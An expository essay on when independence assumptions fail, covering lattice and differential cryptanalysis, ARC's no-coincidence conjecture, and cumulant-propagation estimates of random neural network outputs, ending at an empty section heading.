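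In September 2026, Laarhoven (2026) proved part of the theory in *Dual lattice attacks for bounded distance decoding, revisited*. He considered a single target at a fixed distance from a random lattice and proved, without assuming independence, how many dual vectors are enough to recognise it. He bounded the combined effect of all the dependencies using classical formulas for the mean and variance of sums over random lattices. The result agrees with the prediction of Ducas and Pulles's corrected model. For a target approaching the standard distance, it requires about 2^(0.443n) vectors, whereas the old analysis gave about 2^(0.293n). In 400 dimensions, these are 2¹⁷⁷ and 2¹¹⁷. Some of this difference comes from an inaccurate Gaussian approximation in the old analysis rather than from the independence assumption. The theorem describes very large dimensions and gives no cost for attacking Kyber.

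Kyber's lattices aren't random either. They have extra algebraic structure that makes the system efficient, and the estimates above ignore it. In November 2026 Anthropic shared an attack for quantum computers that exploits this kind of structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, explains that the computation the attack needs grows much more slowly with the size of the system than experts had believed possible. At the sizes in NIST's standards, however, it needs vastly more computation than earlier attacks. Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers. The group recommended continuing the move to the new standards, with the highest security level each application can support.

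### Independent rounds and fixed keys

Differential cryptanalysis, which Eli Biham and Adi Shamir introduced publicly around 1990, is a general version of the idea behind the MD5 collisions. It applies mainly to ciphers that scramble a message in many similar rounds, each controlled by part of a secret key. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and predicts how the difference will change from round to round. If the prediction holds unusually often, the attacker can learn something about the key from the outputs.

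To estimate how often a differential characteristic holds, cryptographers usually multiply the probabilities for each round. In 1991, Xuejia Lai, James Massey and Sean Murphy showed that for a large class of ciphers, this product is exactly right on average if the round keys are chosen independently and uniformly. But most ciphers derive all their round keys from one short key, and an attacker faces one fixed key. Using the product as an estimate for that key also requires assuming that almost every key behaves like the average.

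Multiplying the probabilities for each round can give a figure that is wrong for every key. Suppose the prediction holds in one round only if a certain bit u is 0, and in the next only if u equals a key bit k. If u is equally likely to be 0 or 1, each condition holds with probability 1/2, so the product is 1/4. But when k is 0, the two conditions are the same and hold together with probability 1/2. When k is 1, they contradict each other, so the probability is 0. The figure of 1/4 is only the average over the two keys.

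Tim Beyne and Vincent Rijmen published a systematic way to calculate the probability for a fixed key in 2022. They write it as a sum whose leading term is the usual product. The other terms measure relations between the actual values in different rounds, and their signs depend on the key. In the example, the sum is

1/4 + (−1)ᵏ · 1/4,

which gives 1/2 or 0 as it should. If the extra terms are small for every key, the traditional estimate is safe.

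Beyne and Rijmen applied the method to published attacks on several designs, including Speck and Simon, two ciphers from the US National Security Agency. Several of the attacks were invalid. Most of the others worked only for some keys, but could be improved for those keys. So an independence assumption can make an attack look too strong for some keys and too weak for others, even though the average over keys is exactly right.

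Testing a cipher with many random keys would reveal such variation if the probabilities were large enough to measure. They are often too small, so designers have to rely on calculation in the cases where errors are hardest to notice.

### The announcement of December 2026

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement on 5 December about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased AI models. The companies say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so they are not just programming errors. They do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public.

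The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which were designed to resist quantum computers and, according to the companies, rely on different mathematical principles. The weaknesses are also unrelated to Anthropic's November work on lattices. Both companies told the US government before going public and plan to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027.

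They have not named the affected algorithms or described their methods, and are withholding the exact dates of the discoveries. The comparison with the post-quantum standards suggests that older public-key systems are involved, but the statement does not confirm this. Such systems usually depend on the difficulty of one mathematical problem, and much of the confidence in them comes from decades of failed attempts to solve it. A weakness could come from structure that a random model had left out, as with MD5, or equally from a faster algorithm for a problem that nobody had analysed by treating it as random. The published information does not show whether a random model was at fault.

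## The claim that every large failure has a reason

Nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI knows why the unnamed algorithms are weak, but few mathematicians would doubt that there is a reason. Gowers turned this attitude into the no-coincidence principle, according to which every "apparently outrageous coincidence" in mathematics has a reason.

Gowers uses the principle to explain why people believe things they cannot prove. Nobody has shown that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, or even that the digits don't all become 0s and 1s from some point on. Gowers argues that any such bias would need a reason, and that nearly all the reasons he can imagine would produce a visible bias within the first million digits, but trillions of digits show none. His confidence is therefore a judgement that a certain kind of argument does not exist. He restricts the principle to natural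 statements and adds that larger coincidences have, on average, explanations that are easier to find.

In the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Neyman imagines that 11% of π's digits are 3s. In the first million digits, that excess would be 33 standard deviations. Under the principle, there would be a reason for the excess, though it might be a heuristic argument rather than a proof. The principle does not imply that the pattern would continue.

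The Alignment Research Center (ARC) makes a stronger claim in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. Whenever a heuristic argument fails, it says, a more sophisticated argument would let us understand the failure, and an estimating program should be able to use that argument to correct its answer. For example, treating the terms of the sum L(x) from Pólya's conjecture as independent coin flips gives an estimate of 0, which misses a drift of −0.685√x, or about −22,400 at x = 2³⁰. The zeta function explains this drift, because the coefficient −0.685 is 1/ζ(1/2). ARC expects such a correction to exist every time, including for trained neural networks.

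### Near misses and the number of attempts

The number e^π − π is 19.9991, which is within 0.0009 of a whole number. A random number comes that close with probability 0.0018, or about 1 in 560. But someone looking for curiosities could have tried many other expressions. With three constants, each either e or π, two operations chosen from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and powers, and two ways to place the brackets, there are

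2³ × 5² × 2 = 400

expressions, some of them duplicates. Allowing √2 as a third constant raises the number to 1,350. One or two near misses of this quality are unsurprising in such a collection.

Jacob Hilton of ARC gave a general rule in the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*. If it takes n bits to pick out a statement, and its probability of being true by chance was far below 2⁻ⁿ, then there should be a reason it is true. Picking out one of 400 expressions takes 8.6 bits, and a probability of 0.0018 corresponds to 9.1 bits. The probability is only slightly below the threshold, so the rule does not imply that there is a reason.

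There is a partial reason anyway. Jacobi's theta function is the sum of e^(−πk²t) over all integers k, and a symmetry relates its values at t and 1/t. Differentiating that relation at t = 1 gives

(8π − 2)e^(−π) + (32π − 2)e^(−4π) + … = 1.

The second term is only about 0.0003, so e^π is close to 8π − 2, and e^π − π is close to 7π − 2. Since π is close to 22/7, 7π − 2 is close to 20. The two approximations are off by 0.0080 and 0.0089 in opposite directions, so e^π − π differs from 20 by only about 0.0009. The theta function therefore explains why e^π − π is within about 0.01 of 20, and luck seems enough to account for the last factor of ten.

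Gowers discusses a much more extreme case:

e^(π√163) = 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…

A random number comes as close to an integer as e^(π√163) does with probability 1.5 × 10⁻¹², or about 39 bits. Typing the expression on a calculator with 16 keys takes seven symbols (e, a power sign, π, a root sign and three digits), or 28 bits. The expected number of near misses this good among all seven-symbol strings is only about 1/2,500, so by Hilton's rule there should be a reason. The reason, from number theory, is that the number is the sum of a series whose first two terms are the integers 640,320³ and 744, and whose remaining terms are tiny. The size of those remaining terms also explains why the run of nines after the decimal point stops after twelve places.

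Bit counts depend on the choice of language, and a different set of keys would change both totals by a few bits. That could change the conclusion about e^π − π but probably not the one about e^(π√163). People also notice numbers close to simple fractions or to other famous constants, so counting only the expressions on a list underestimates the number of attempts.

### ARC's computational conjecture

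ARC restricted the principle to reversible circuits to make it precise enough to be true or false. Each gate in such a circuit turns different inputs into different outputs, so the whole circuit rearranges the possible strings of bits. A reversible circuit C that acts on 3n bits has the property P(C) if no input ending in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros.

The Alignment Research Center conjectures that there is a verifier V, an algorithm that runs in polynomial time and receives a circuit C along with a string of advice, such that:

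- for every circuit C with the property P(C), some advice of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no such advice makes V accept.

A random circuit here could have n² layers of n gates. Each gate acts on three randomly assigned bits and is one of the 8! = 40,320 reversible operations on three bits, chosen at random.

To see why P(C) should almost never hold by chance, suppose that a random circuit behaves like a random rearrangement of all the strings. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each produces an output ending in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The expected number of such cases is 2ⁿ, and treating them as independent gives the probability that there are none as

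(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 20, this probability is about 10^(−455,000). There are at most about 10^(69,600) circuits of the kind just described, so we should not expect even one of them to have the property by chance. ARC allows for selection by comparing the number of bits needed to specify a circuit with log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of the coincidence. Here the number of bits is far smaller.

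Some circuits do have the property, though. One flips every bit, so n zeros at the end become n ones. More generally, one of the last n bits may pass through every layer unaffected by the other bits, though gates may flip it or move it to another position. If it arrives among the last n positions as a 1, the output cannot end in n zeros. A random gate treats a given bit this way with probability 3/35. For n = 20 and 400 layers, a random circuit contains such a path with probability about 10⁻⁴²⁶, which is tiny but vastly larger than 10^(−455,000). The advice could be the bit's route, which V can check gate by gate.

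Under the conjecture, one verifier can recognise every kind of structure that produces the property. ARC's researchers sampled small circuits at random from those with the property, and each time the reason the circuit had it was obvious on inspection. Larger circuits could have the property for much subtler reasons.

ARC had rejected some simpler versions of the claim. It first considered circuits whose single output bit is always 1, but many random circuits with one output bit are constant anyway, and a verifier could do well just by testing a few inputs. ARC also tried a version about graphs with unusually many triangles, which turned out to be true, but for a reason too simple to be informative.

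### NP, coNP and the 99% clause

The class coNP contains the problems for which every "no" answer, rather than every "yes" answer as in NP, has a proof that an efficient program can check. One bad input is enough to prove that a circuit lacks the property, but proving that it has the property means ruling out all 2²ⁿ inputs.

Deciding whether a circuit has the property is as hard as any problem in coNP. Given an ordinary circuit D with n input bits and one output bit, one can build a reversible circuit on three blocks of n bits that flips every bit of the last block if D outputs 0 on the first block, and otherwise changes nothing. This new circuit has the property exactly when D never outputs 1. The conjecture would therefore be equivalent to NP = coNP if the verifier had to reject every circuit without the property, rather than just 99% of random circuits. Most complexity theorists and ARC's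 researchers think that NP and coNP differ.

The 99% clause makes the verifier's task much easier because V only has to detect structure that might produce the property. Consider a circuit that leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Only 2ⁿ inputs to the scrambled part end in n zeros, so the expected number of bad cases is 1 and the circuit has the property with probability about 1/e, or 37%. V must accept all circuits of this type that have the property. It may also accept the rest, because such circuits are extremely rare among random ones. Even so, many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false, according to a comment from ARC on *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

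One reader of the post argued on the Alignment Forum that, under an extra assumption, 99% can be replaced by any fixed percentage below 100%, except that V must accept the tiny share of random circuits that have the property.

1. Call it a mistake when V accepts a circuit that lacks the property. Whether V has made a mistake on a given circuit is a question in NP.
2. Deciding whether a circuit lacks the property is among the hardest problems in NP, so an efficient procedure can translate every circuit C into another circuit C′ that lacks the property exactly when C was a mistake.
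3. If C has the property, it was not a mistake, so C′ has the property too. A stricter verifier can therefore demand advice for both C and C′ without rejecting any circuit it should accept.
4. If V rejects C′ for some of the mistakes, the stricter verifier makes fewer of them. Repeating the procedure reduces them further.

The extra assumption is that each round removes at least some fixed share of the remaining mistakes. If that share is a tenth, 88 rounds reduce the mistakes from 1% to one in a million. However, if each translation squares the size of the circuit, 88 rounds raise it to the power 2⁸⁸, which still counts as polynomial but is useless in practice. The author was inclined to think the conjecture is false.

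The conjecture would be hard to refute. If NP = coNP, the conjecture is true, so disproving it would also prove that NP and coNP differ, and hence that P and NP differ. Another reader pointed out that nobody can refute it by presenting a family of circuits with a proof that they all have the property, because the proof could serve as the advice. A refutation would have to show that a bad circuit exists for every verifier without identifying one. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, can be neither proved nor disproved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because it seems impossible to rule out that some circuit has the property by chance.

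### Wide neural networks as a baseline

In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) looked for a version of the conjecture closer to AI. They considered networks with random, untrained weights and asked when the outputs for different inputs are nearly independent, as they would be for a random function. This depends on the activation function, the simple nonlinear function that the network applies at each layer. For very wide networks with suitably scaled weights, the outputs become nearly independent as depth increases if and only if this function averages to zero over a standard Gaussian.

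The popular function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, does not meet this condition. If two inputs are uncorrelated, then by Dunbar and Aaronson's formula the correlation between the network's responses to them is 0.32 after one application of ReLU, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and it approaches 1 with further applications. A very deep network with ReLU therefore responds almost identically to all inputs. With the function tanh, or with ReLU minus about 0.4, the correlation shrinks towards 0. One constant can thus determine whether treating a random network as a random function is reasonable or badly wrong.

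Dunbar and Aaronson then state a no-coincidence conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. It concerns networks with the property that no input of 1s and −1s makes every output entry negative. As stated, this property is too common to be an outrageous coincidence. There are 2ⁿ such inputs, and each makes every output entry negative with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the expected number that do so is 1. If the outputs are close to independent, about 37% of networks have the property, which conflicts with the requirement that V reject 99% of networks. If the property covered only half of the output entries, the expected number would rise to 2^(n/2) and the property would be rare.

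The theorem is also weaker than its counterpart for reversible circuits, since it shows that the dependence between outputs shrinks polynomially, whereas for random reversible circuits it is exponentially small. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true. If ARC's original conjecture is false, they would see that as evidence that inscrutable circuits may be common and that we should expect them inside AI models. ARC has said a refutation might lead it to change its research direction.

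### What could count against the principle

The large failures in number theory and cryptography described so far all have explanations. This supports the claim less than it seems to, because people often recognise a failure only when they find its cause. For thirteen years, people took the missing squares in Fuchs and Sanden's circle data for ordinary gaps. They counted them as a failure of the heuristic only after Haag and colleagues found the reciprocity law behind them, and nobody would have listed them if there had been no such law.

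Anomalies that people noticed before they could explain them are better evidence. The tables of irreducible polynomials showed zeros where the prediction was in the thousands, and simulations using the R250 generator gave the wrong energy for a magnet whose exact energy was known. Researchers later found the reason in both cases. But these are a few well-chosen examples, and nobody keeps a list of unexplained anomalies.

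Even such a register could not refute the informal principle, since defenders of the principle can always say that the reason has not been found yet. In *Opinion 90*, Doron Zeilberger calls the belief that every coincidence has a reason unproved and unprovable. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) argues that mathematicians' usual picture of their work, including Gowers's account, is hard to reconcile with what complexity theory has shown about finding proofs.

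A reader of ARC's post objected that most true statements are arbitrary. A simple program may stop after exactly 100 steps, and the only explanation may be that it did so when someone ran it. Mathematicians rarely meet such cases because they choose to study things with structure. The reader also cited Gödel's result that some short true statements have only extremely long proofs.

ARC answers that a reason need not be a proof. Its example is Chebyshev's bias, the tendency for primes with remainder 3 when divided by 4 to outnumber those with remainder 1. The bias has a good heuristic explanation, similar to the one for the bias between π(x) and li(x), but a full proof still requires unproved assumptions. Hilton's rule doesn't require a reason for when the arbitrary program stops, because specifying the program takes many bits and stopping at some particular step is not very surprising. This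 answers the example, but it doesn't show that every coincidence that meets the rule's criteria has a reason.

Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in August 2026, defended the wider claim in *Returning to ARC*. He describes ARC's plan as resting on two bets: that all computational phenomena have good explanations, and that finding them for neural networks is feasible. He supports the first bet by appealing to experience with unexpected results. For example, simulated billiard balls might gather on one side of the table, or a search method expected to work 1% of the time might work 99% of the time. He writes that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood the result well enough to predict it from the mechanism. He considers the first bet very likely to succeed but gives the second less than even odds.

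One commenter called the plan a bet on P = NP. Christiano replied that it might well fail but has nothing to do with that question. He is right that explanations can exist whether or not P = NP, since a short explanation can exist even if no efficient method finds it. A more serious problem, which he acknowledges, is that machine learning is an exception to the experience he appeals to. Nobody can yet predict from a language model's weights how often it will solve a given type of mathematics problem. Christiano thinks that such models differ from other computational systems only in being more complex. The Alignment Research Center admits that it does not fully understand any non-trivial case in which structure makes an estimate fail and an argument repairs it.

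### The recent record of settled conjectures

AI has recently settled enough open problems that we can look at how they turned out. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. OpenAI released results on 372 problems in October, and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 78 of these results (21%) were counterexamples.

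So most of these results were not counterexamples, but we can learn little from that about how reliable heuristic estimates are. Many of the problems never had a random model, and even when there is one, it may predict a counterexample. A coin-flip model correctly suggested that the conjectures of Pólya and Mertens were false, and a simple count correctly suggested that Euler's equation in fourth powers had solutions. To measure the reliability of heuristics, someone would need to record the estimate for each problem before it was settled.

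The settled problems are also a poor test of whether reasons always exist, because each now has a proof or a counterexample. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems, and any coincidence without a reason would most likely be among the roughly 3,600 it did not settle.

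## Estimating a random neural network's average output from its weights

A neural network with random weights is a cleaner test of heuristic estimates than a list of open problems. We usually can't compute its exact average output, but we can check an estimate by running the network on billions of inputs.

### Deducing an average instead of sampling it

The networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which alternate between multiplying a list of n numbers by an n × n matrix of weights and applying ReLU to each result. Each position in the list is called a neuron, and n is the network's width. The weights are drawn at random once and then stay fixed. The task is to find the average of each output when each input number is drawn independently from a standard Gaussian distribution.

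The average output over all possible networks and inputs would be 0, because each final weight is as likely to be negative as positive. The hard part is finding how far one particular network's average output is from 0. Since the question is about random inputs, the random model is exact, and any error must come from the calculation.

The expected squared error of Monte Carlo sampling is the variance of a single output divided by the number of network runs, so cutting the typical error tenfold takes a hundred times as many runs. A mechanistic estimate is computed from the weights instead and does not rely on the assumption that untried inputs resemble those already tried.

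The Alignment Research Center illustrates the difference with whole numbers. Let λ(i) be +1 if i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The sum of λ(i) for i up to x is the L(x) of Pólya's conjecture. The task is to estimate the average of λ(i) for i up to 2³⁰. Suppose someone computes λ for 1,000 of these numbers, chosen at random, and finds 480 values of +1 and 520 of −1. The sampling estimate is then −40/1,000, or −0.04.

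The mechanistic estimate starts at 0, on the assumption that +1 and −1 are equally common and the values are unrelated. The 1,000 known values add −40 to the total and the unknown ones add 0, so the estimate becomes −40/2³⁰, or about −0.00000004. Judging by the drift in L(x), the true average is probably near −0.00002. Sampling with 1,000 values is typically off by 0.03. Getting within 0.00002 would take more than two billion values, more than there are numbers up to 2³⁰.

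In a footnote to this example, ARC says that the lack of correlation between values is unproved, but wrongly adds that it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis bounds the sum L(x), but values with a small sum can still be related. The sequence +1, −1, +1, −1, … never adds up to more than 1, yet each value determines the next. The values of λ are also dependent, because doubling a number adds one prime factor and so λ(2i) = −λ(i) for every i. Whether λ(i) and λ(i + 1) are correlated over the long run is a separate question, the subject of Chowla's conjecture. The example still works despite the mistake, because the error of the starting estimate depends only on the size of the sum.

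Refusing to generalise from samples can also lead to large errors. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) imagines a network for which a simple heuristic argument predicts an average of 0, but which outputs 1 on all of the hundred inputs tried. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. If there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, the mechanistic estimate is only 100/2¹⁰⁰, because no known feature of the network connects those hundred inputs to the rest. If the network outputs 1 on every input, the mechanistic estimate stays near 0 until someone explains why. ARC accepts this error because it believes that a short explanation would exist.

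### The matching sampling principle

ARC states this belief as the matching sampling principle. For every type of network there should be an estimating algorithm, and for every network of that type there should be an explanation about as short as the list of weights. Given the weights and the explanation, for every tolerance ε, the algorithm should:

- take no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network;
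- have a squared error of at most ε² times the variance of the output;
- be mechanistic.

The first two conditions match what 1/ε² random samples would achieve. The principle as stated so far allows an explanation that simply contains the answer. ARC therefore splits the input into two parts and asks for the average output over one part when the other is set to a random value, because a short explanation can't list the answers for every value. "Mechanistic" still has no formal definition, so the principle is not yet a precise conjecture.

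Suppose a simple argument gives an estimate of 0.5 for the average output of a circuit with 100 input bits, but the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 samples would reveal the discrepancy. Under the no-coincidence principle, the discrepancy must have a cause, which the explanation can include. For example, several gates might use the same inputs. Or the output might depend on only ten of the bits and happen to be 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation can then list the ten bits, but the algorithm has to check the combinations itself.

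If the algorithm has time to check only 512 of the outputs, it can count half of the rest as 1s. If we treat the outputs as coin flips, its expected squared error is 1/8,192, compared with 1/2,048 for 512 random samples. The improvement is not dramatic, which is why ARC's principle is only that an algorithm can do as well as sampling.

ARC expects much larger gains when a network has structure to exploit. If a catastrophic output requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating each condition's probability separately takes roughly three million samples in total, whereas observing the catastrophe directly takes about 10¹⁸. This gain depends on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

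ARC also hoped to prove a slightly stronger claim that would avoid the undefined word. The claim concerns the sum of an estimator's squared errors after one run's worth of computing, after two runs' worth, and so on. For sampling, these errors shrink like 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, so their sum is infinite. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always has a finite sum. Researchers could then have searched for estimators with this purely formal property.

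In December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported a counterexample in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, which an internal OpenAI model found and they verified in Lean. It disproves a version of the conjecture about random oracles and makes the main version very likely false. They think it reveals a fundamental obstacle to the stronger conjecture but does not contradict the matching sampling principle, and their confidence in that principle has fallen only slightly. They did find mechanistic estimators with a finite sum for some problems, such as estimating what fraction of assignments satisfy a random logical formula. But many refined sampling methods also have a finite sum, so this property would not have distinguished mechanistic estimators even if the conjecture had been true.

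### Two neurons with the same input

If x is drawn from a standard Gaussian, ReLU(x) is 0 half the time and x otherwise, and its mean is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Suppose two neurons each have this distribution and we want the average of their product. If we assume they are independent, we get 0.399², or about 0.159. But if both neurons compute ReLU(x), the true value is 0.5, and if one computes ReLU(x) and the other ReLU(−x), it is 0, because one of them is always 0. Studying either neuron alone would not distinguish these cases.

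A mistake about the product leads to wrong averages in the next layer. Let A = ReLU(x) and B = ReLU(−x), and suppose the next layer computes ReLU(A − B) and ReLU(A + B). Since A − B = x and A + B = |x|, the true averages are 0.399 and 0.798. A layer-by-layer estimate treats A − B and A + B as roughly Gaussian, with whatever statistics it kept from the previous layer, instead of using these identities.

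| Statistics kept | Average of ReLU(A − B) | Average of ReLU(A + B) |
|---|---|---|
| Means and variances, presuming independence | 0.329 | 0.871 |
| Also the covariance of A and B | 0.399 | 0.824 |
| Also the third cumulant | 0.399 | 0.802 |
| True value | 0.399 | 0.798 |

If A and B were independent, A − B and A + B would both have variance 0.68. They are negatively correlated, so the variances are actually 1 and 0.36. Including the covariance in the estimate corrects both variances. The first average is then exact because A − B equals x, which is Gaussian. The second is still 3% too high because A + B equals |x|, which has a skewed distribution. Including the third cumulant, which measures this skew, removes most of the remaining error.

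### Passing statistics through the layers

Cumulant propagation applies the same idea to a whole network. Christiano and colleagues introduced it for arithmetic circuits in 2022, and Wu, Lecomte and colleagues developed it for MLPs in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). The simplest version, mean propagation, keeps a mean for each neuron and one average variance for the whole layer, and repeats two steps.

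1. For the matrix multiplication, each neuron in the next layer receives a weighted sum of the current ones. The mean of that sum is the same weighted sum of the means. If the current neurons are uncorrelated, its variance is the average variance multiplied by the sum of the squared weights.
2. For ReLU, treat the weighted sum as Gaussian and calculate the mean and variance after ReLU from an exact formula. Then average the variances over the layer.

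The means at the output are the estimate. With one hidden layer the estimate is exact, because a weighted sum of Gaussian inputs is Gaussian. In later layers, the sums are over ReLU outputs and are only approximately Gaussian. The approximation improves with width because each sum has more terms.

Covariance propagation keeps the covariance of every pair of neurons. The matrix step is again exact. If Σ is the table of covariances and W the matrix of weights, the new table is WΣWᵀ. For ReLU, the method multiplies the covariance of two different neurons by the probability that the first one's input is positive and by the same probability for the second. This works because ReLU passes on changes in a positive input and blocks changes in a negative one. For two standard Gaussian inputs with correlation ρ, the result is ρ/4, whereas the exact covariance is

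ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) + …

In a random network of width 256, a typical correlation is around 1/16. The first term is then 0.0156 and the next is only 0.0003, so dropping the second changes the result very little. But in the example with A and B, where ρ is −1, keeping only the first term would give −0.25 instead of −0.159.

Higher orders cover groups of three or more neurons, which can be dependent even when every pair is uncorrelated, as with the numbers from the R250 generator. Tracking these groups takes a lot of computation, because at width 256 there are about 33,000 different second-order cumulants, 2.8 million third-order ones and 183 million fourth-order ones. Wu and colleagues found a compact way to represent the highest-order cumulants, which reduces the computation by a factor of about n without changing the answer.

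### What Wu and colleagues proved and measured

Their theorems fix the number of hidden layers and let the width n grow. The weights are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 2/n, and polynomials take the place of ReLU. For any ε that shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n, the basic method reaches a squared error of order ε² in time of order

n²/ε²,

which is also what sampling needs. If ε² is at most of order 1/n², the compact version takes time of order n/ε² and is therefore faster by a factor of n. This condition restricts the speed-up to fairly accurate estimates, at least as good as those from covariance propagation.

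The guarantee applies to the average over random weights, so it allows large errors in rare networks. The theorems leave out constant factors, which may depend on the depth. They also don't cover ReLU, which the experiments mostly used, though Wu and colleagues believe the proofs can be extended to it.

The experiments covered widths from 4 to 256 and depths from 2 to 12 hidden layers, with five random networks for each setting. Averages over about 17 billion random inputs served as the true values. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the compact methods were around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling, measured by squared error for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, the advantage was a factor of around 10 to 100. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the random inputs more evenly, improved on ordinary sampling by at most about a factor of 10.

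These comparisons count operations rather than seconds. In the current code, calculations that hardly affect the count take up most of the running time. Wu and colleagues expect better programming to fix this.

### Repeated neurons, depth and small widths

The shortcut ρ/4 is accurate for two different neurons but not for a neuron paired with itself. In that case ρ is 1, and the shortcut gives a variance of 0.25, which is 27% below the true variance of ReLU(x), 0.341, whatever the network's width. The estimated average output of a neuron in the next layer is then about 14% too low if its input is centred on 0.

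Only n of a layer's n² pairs are self-pairs, but they affect the next layer's variance more than all the other pairs together. The weighted sum that gives this variance multiplies each self-pair by a squared weight, which is always positive, so the n contributions add up to an amount that stays fixed as the network gets wider. The contributions from pairs of different neurons have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving a total of order 1/√n.

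Wu and colleagues handle repeated neurons separately by calculating statistics for powers of the ReLU output. If the highest order they track, K, is odd, they also keep one summary number from order K+1, just as mean propagation keeps the average variance. With both adjustments, the squared error shrinks like 1/n^K, where n is the network's width. When they removed the adjustments, the error stopped shrinking with width and the method was no longer competitive with sampling.

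Depth causes a different problem. Wu and colleagues conjecture that for L hidden layers the squared error, measured relative to the variance of one output, is at most a constant times

(L/n)^K,

and their measurements roughly agree. Doubling the depth would then multiply the error of the fourth-order method by 16, while sampling's relative error would not change. At width 256 with eight hidden layers, the fourth-order method is already less accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation. The theorems imply that it would win again in a wide enough network.

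At small widths, keeping more cumulants can make the estimate worse. Cumulants correct a Gaussian approximation, and a sum over a few neurons may be so far from Gaussian that the later corrections are no smaller than the earlier ones. Wu and colleagues omit from their plots results with a squared error more than ten times that of a single random run. They do not know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling in very deep networks, or in a network of fixed width as the required accuracy increases without limit.

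### Rare events

Sampling is especially poor at estimating small probabilities. If an event has probability p, the estimate from N samples has an expected squared error of about p/N, while guessing 0 has a squared error of p². Guessing 0 therefore has the smaller expected error when p is below about 1/N.

Wu and colleagues tested this with networks of width 256 and four hidden layers. They replaced the last ReLU with a function that is 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that each average was a probability. With about as much computation as the third-order method used, they could do 5,695 sampling runs, so sampling was worse than guessing 0 for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. The third-order method had a relative error below 30% for probabilities around 2 in a million, and it beat every alternative they tried for probabilities down to about 2 in 100 million.

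This is strong evidence for random networks, but the rare event was simple. It occurred when a weighted sum of many neurons exceeded a fixed threshold, so the method mainly had to extrapolate a nearly Gaussian curve into its tail. Such extrapolation can fail further into the tail, as it did for the scores in the dual attack on learning with errors. The experiment also didn't test weights chosen to cause a particular rare event.

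### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd invited others to find better methods. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC acknowledged that its own methods break down as networks get deeper. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling altogether.

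The main competition began with networks that were hard for cumulant methods. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), they had width 256 and 32 layers, four times the depth used in the warm-up round. The computing budget was enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs of a network. In AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the organisers reported that the best methods in Phase 1 were mostly variations on sampling.

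One participant compiled *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey of the published entries, with the help of a language model. It cites measurements in which the third-order method's advantage over sampling fell from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32, where the method also became unstable. The fourth-order version ran out of memory. In the simpler methods, each layer passed on the small errors in the means almost undiminished, so they accumulated over the 32 layers. Depth also helps sampling. Dunbar and Aaronson's formula gives a correlation of about 0.97 between the responses to two unrelated inputs after 32 ReLU layers, so even one run comes fairly close to the average.

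Many of the sampling methods also used facts about the network. Doubling the input to these networks doubles the output, so entrants could average over the input's length exactly and sample only its direction. Two teams independently arrived at the same evenly spread set of 66,048 directions. Another team first identified neurons that were almost always on or almost always off and concentrated its samples on the rest. The survey can't show what the winning methods were, because the entrants at the top of the public leaderboard had published nothing.

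For Phase 2, the organisers used networks of width 1,024 with 16 layers to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. This reduced the ratio of depth to width, which controls the conjectured error, from 1/8 to 1/64. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), one entrant's write-up, describes a weighted average of 75% a form of covariance propagation and 25% sampling. On 100 public test networks, the entrant found that this blend was more accurate than either method alone. Blending can help because the systematic errors of covariance propagation and the random errors of sampling often partly cancel.

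## Tests of independence assumptions on trained networks

The networks in the White-Box Estimation Challenge had random weights. Training adjusts the weights together until the network performs a task, so the parts of a trained network can depend on one another in ways a model of random weights leaves out. Researchers have tested independence assumptions on small language models and tried to deduce the accuracy of trained networks with as few as ten weights.

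### Estimating the probability of a rare token

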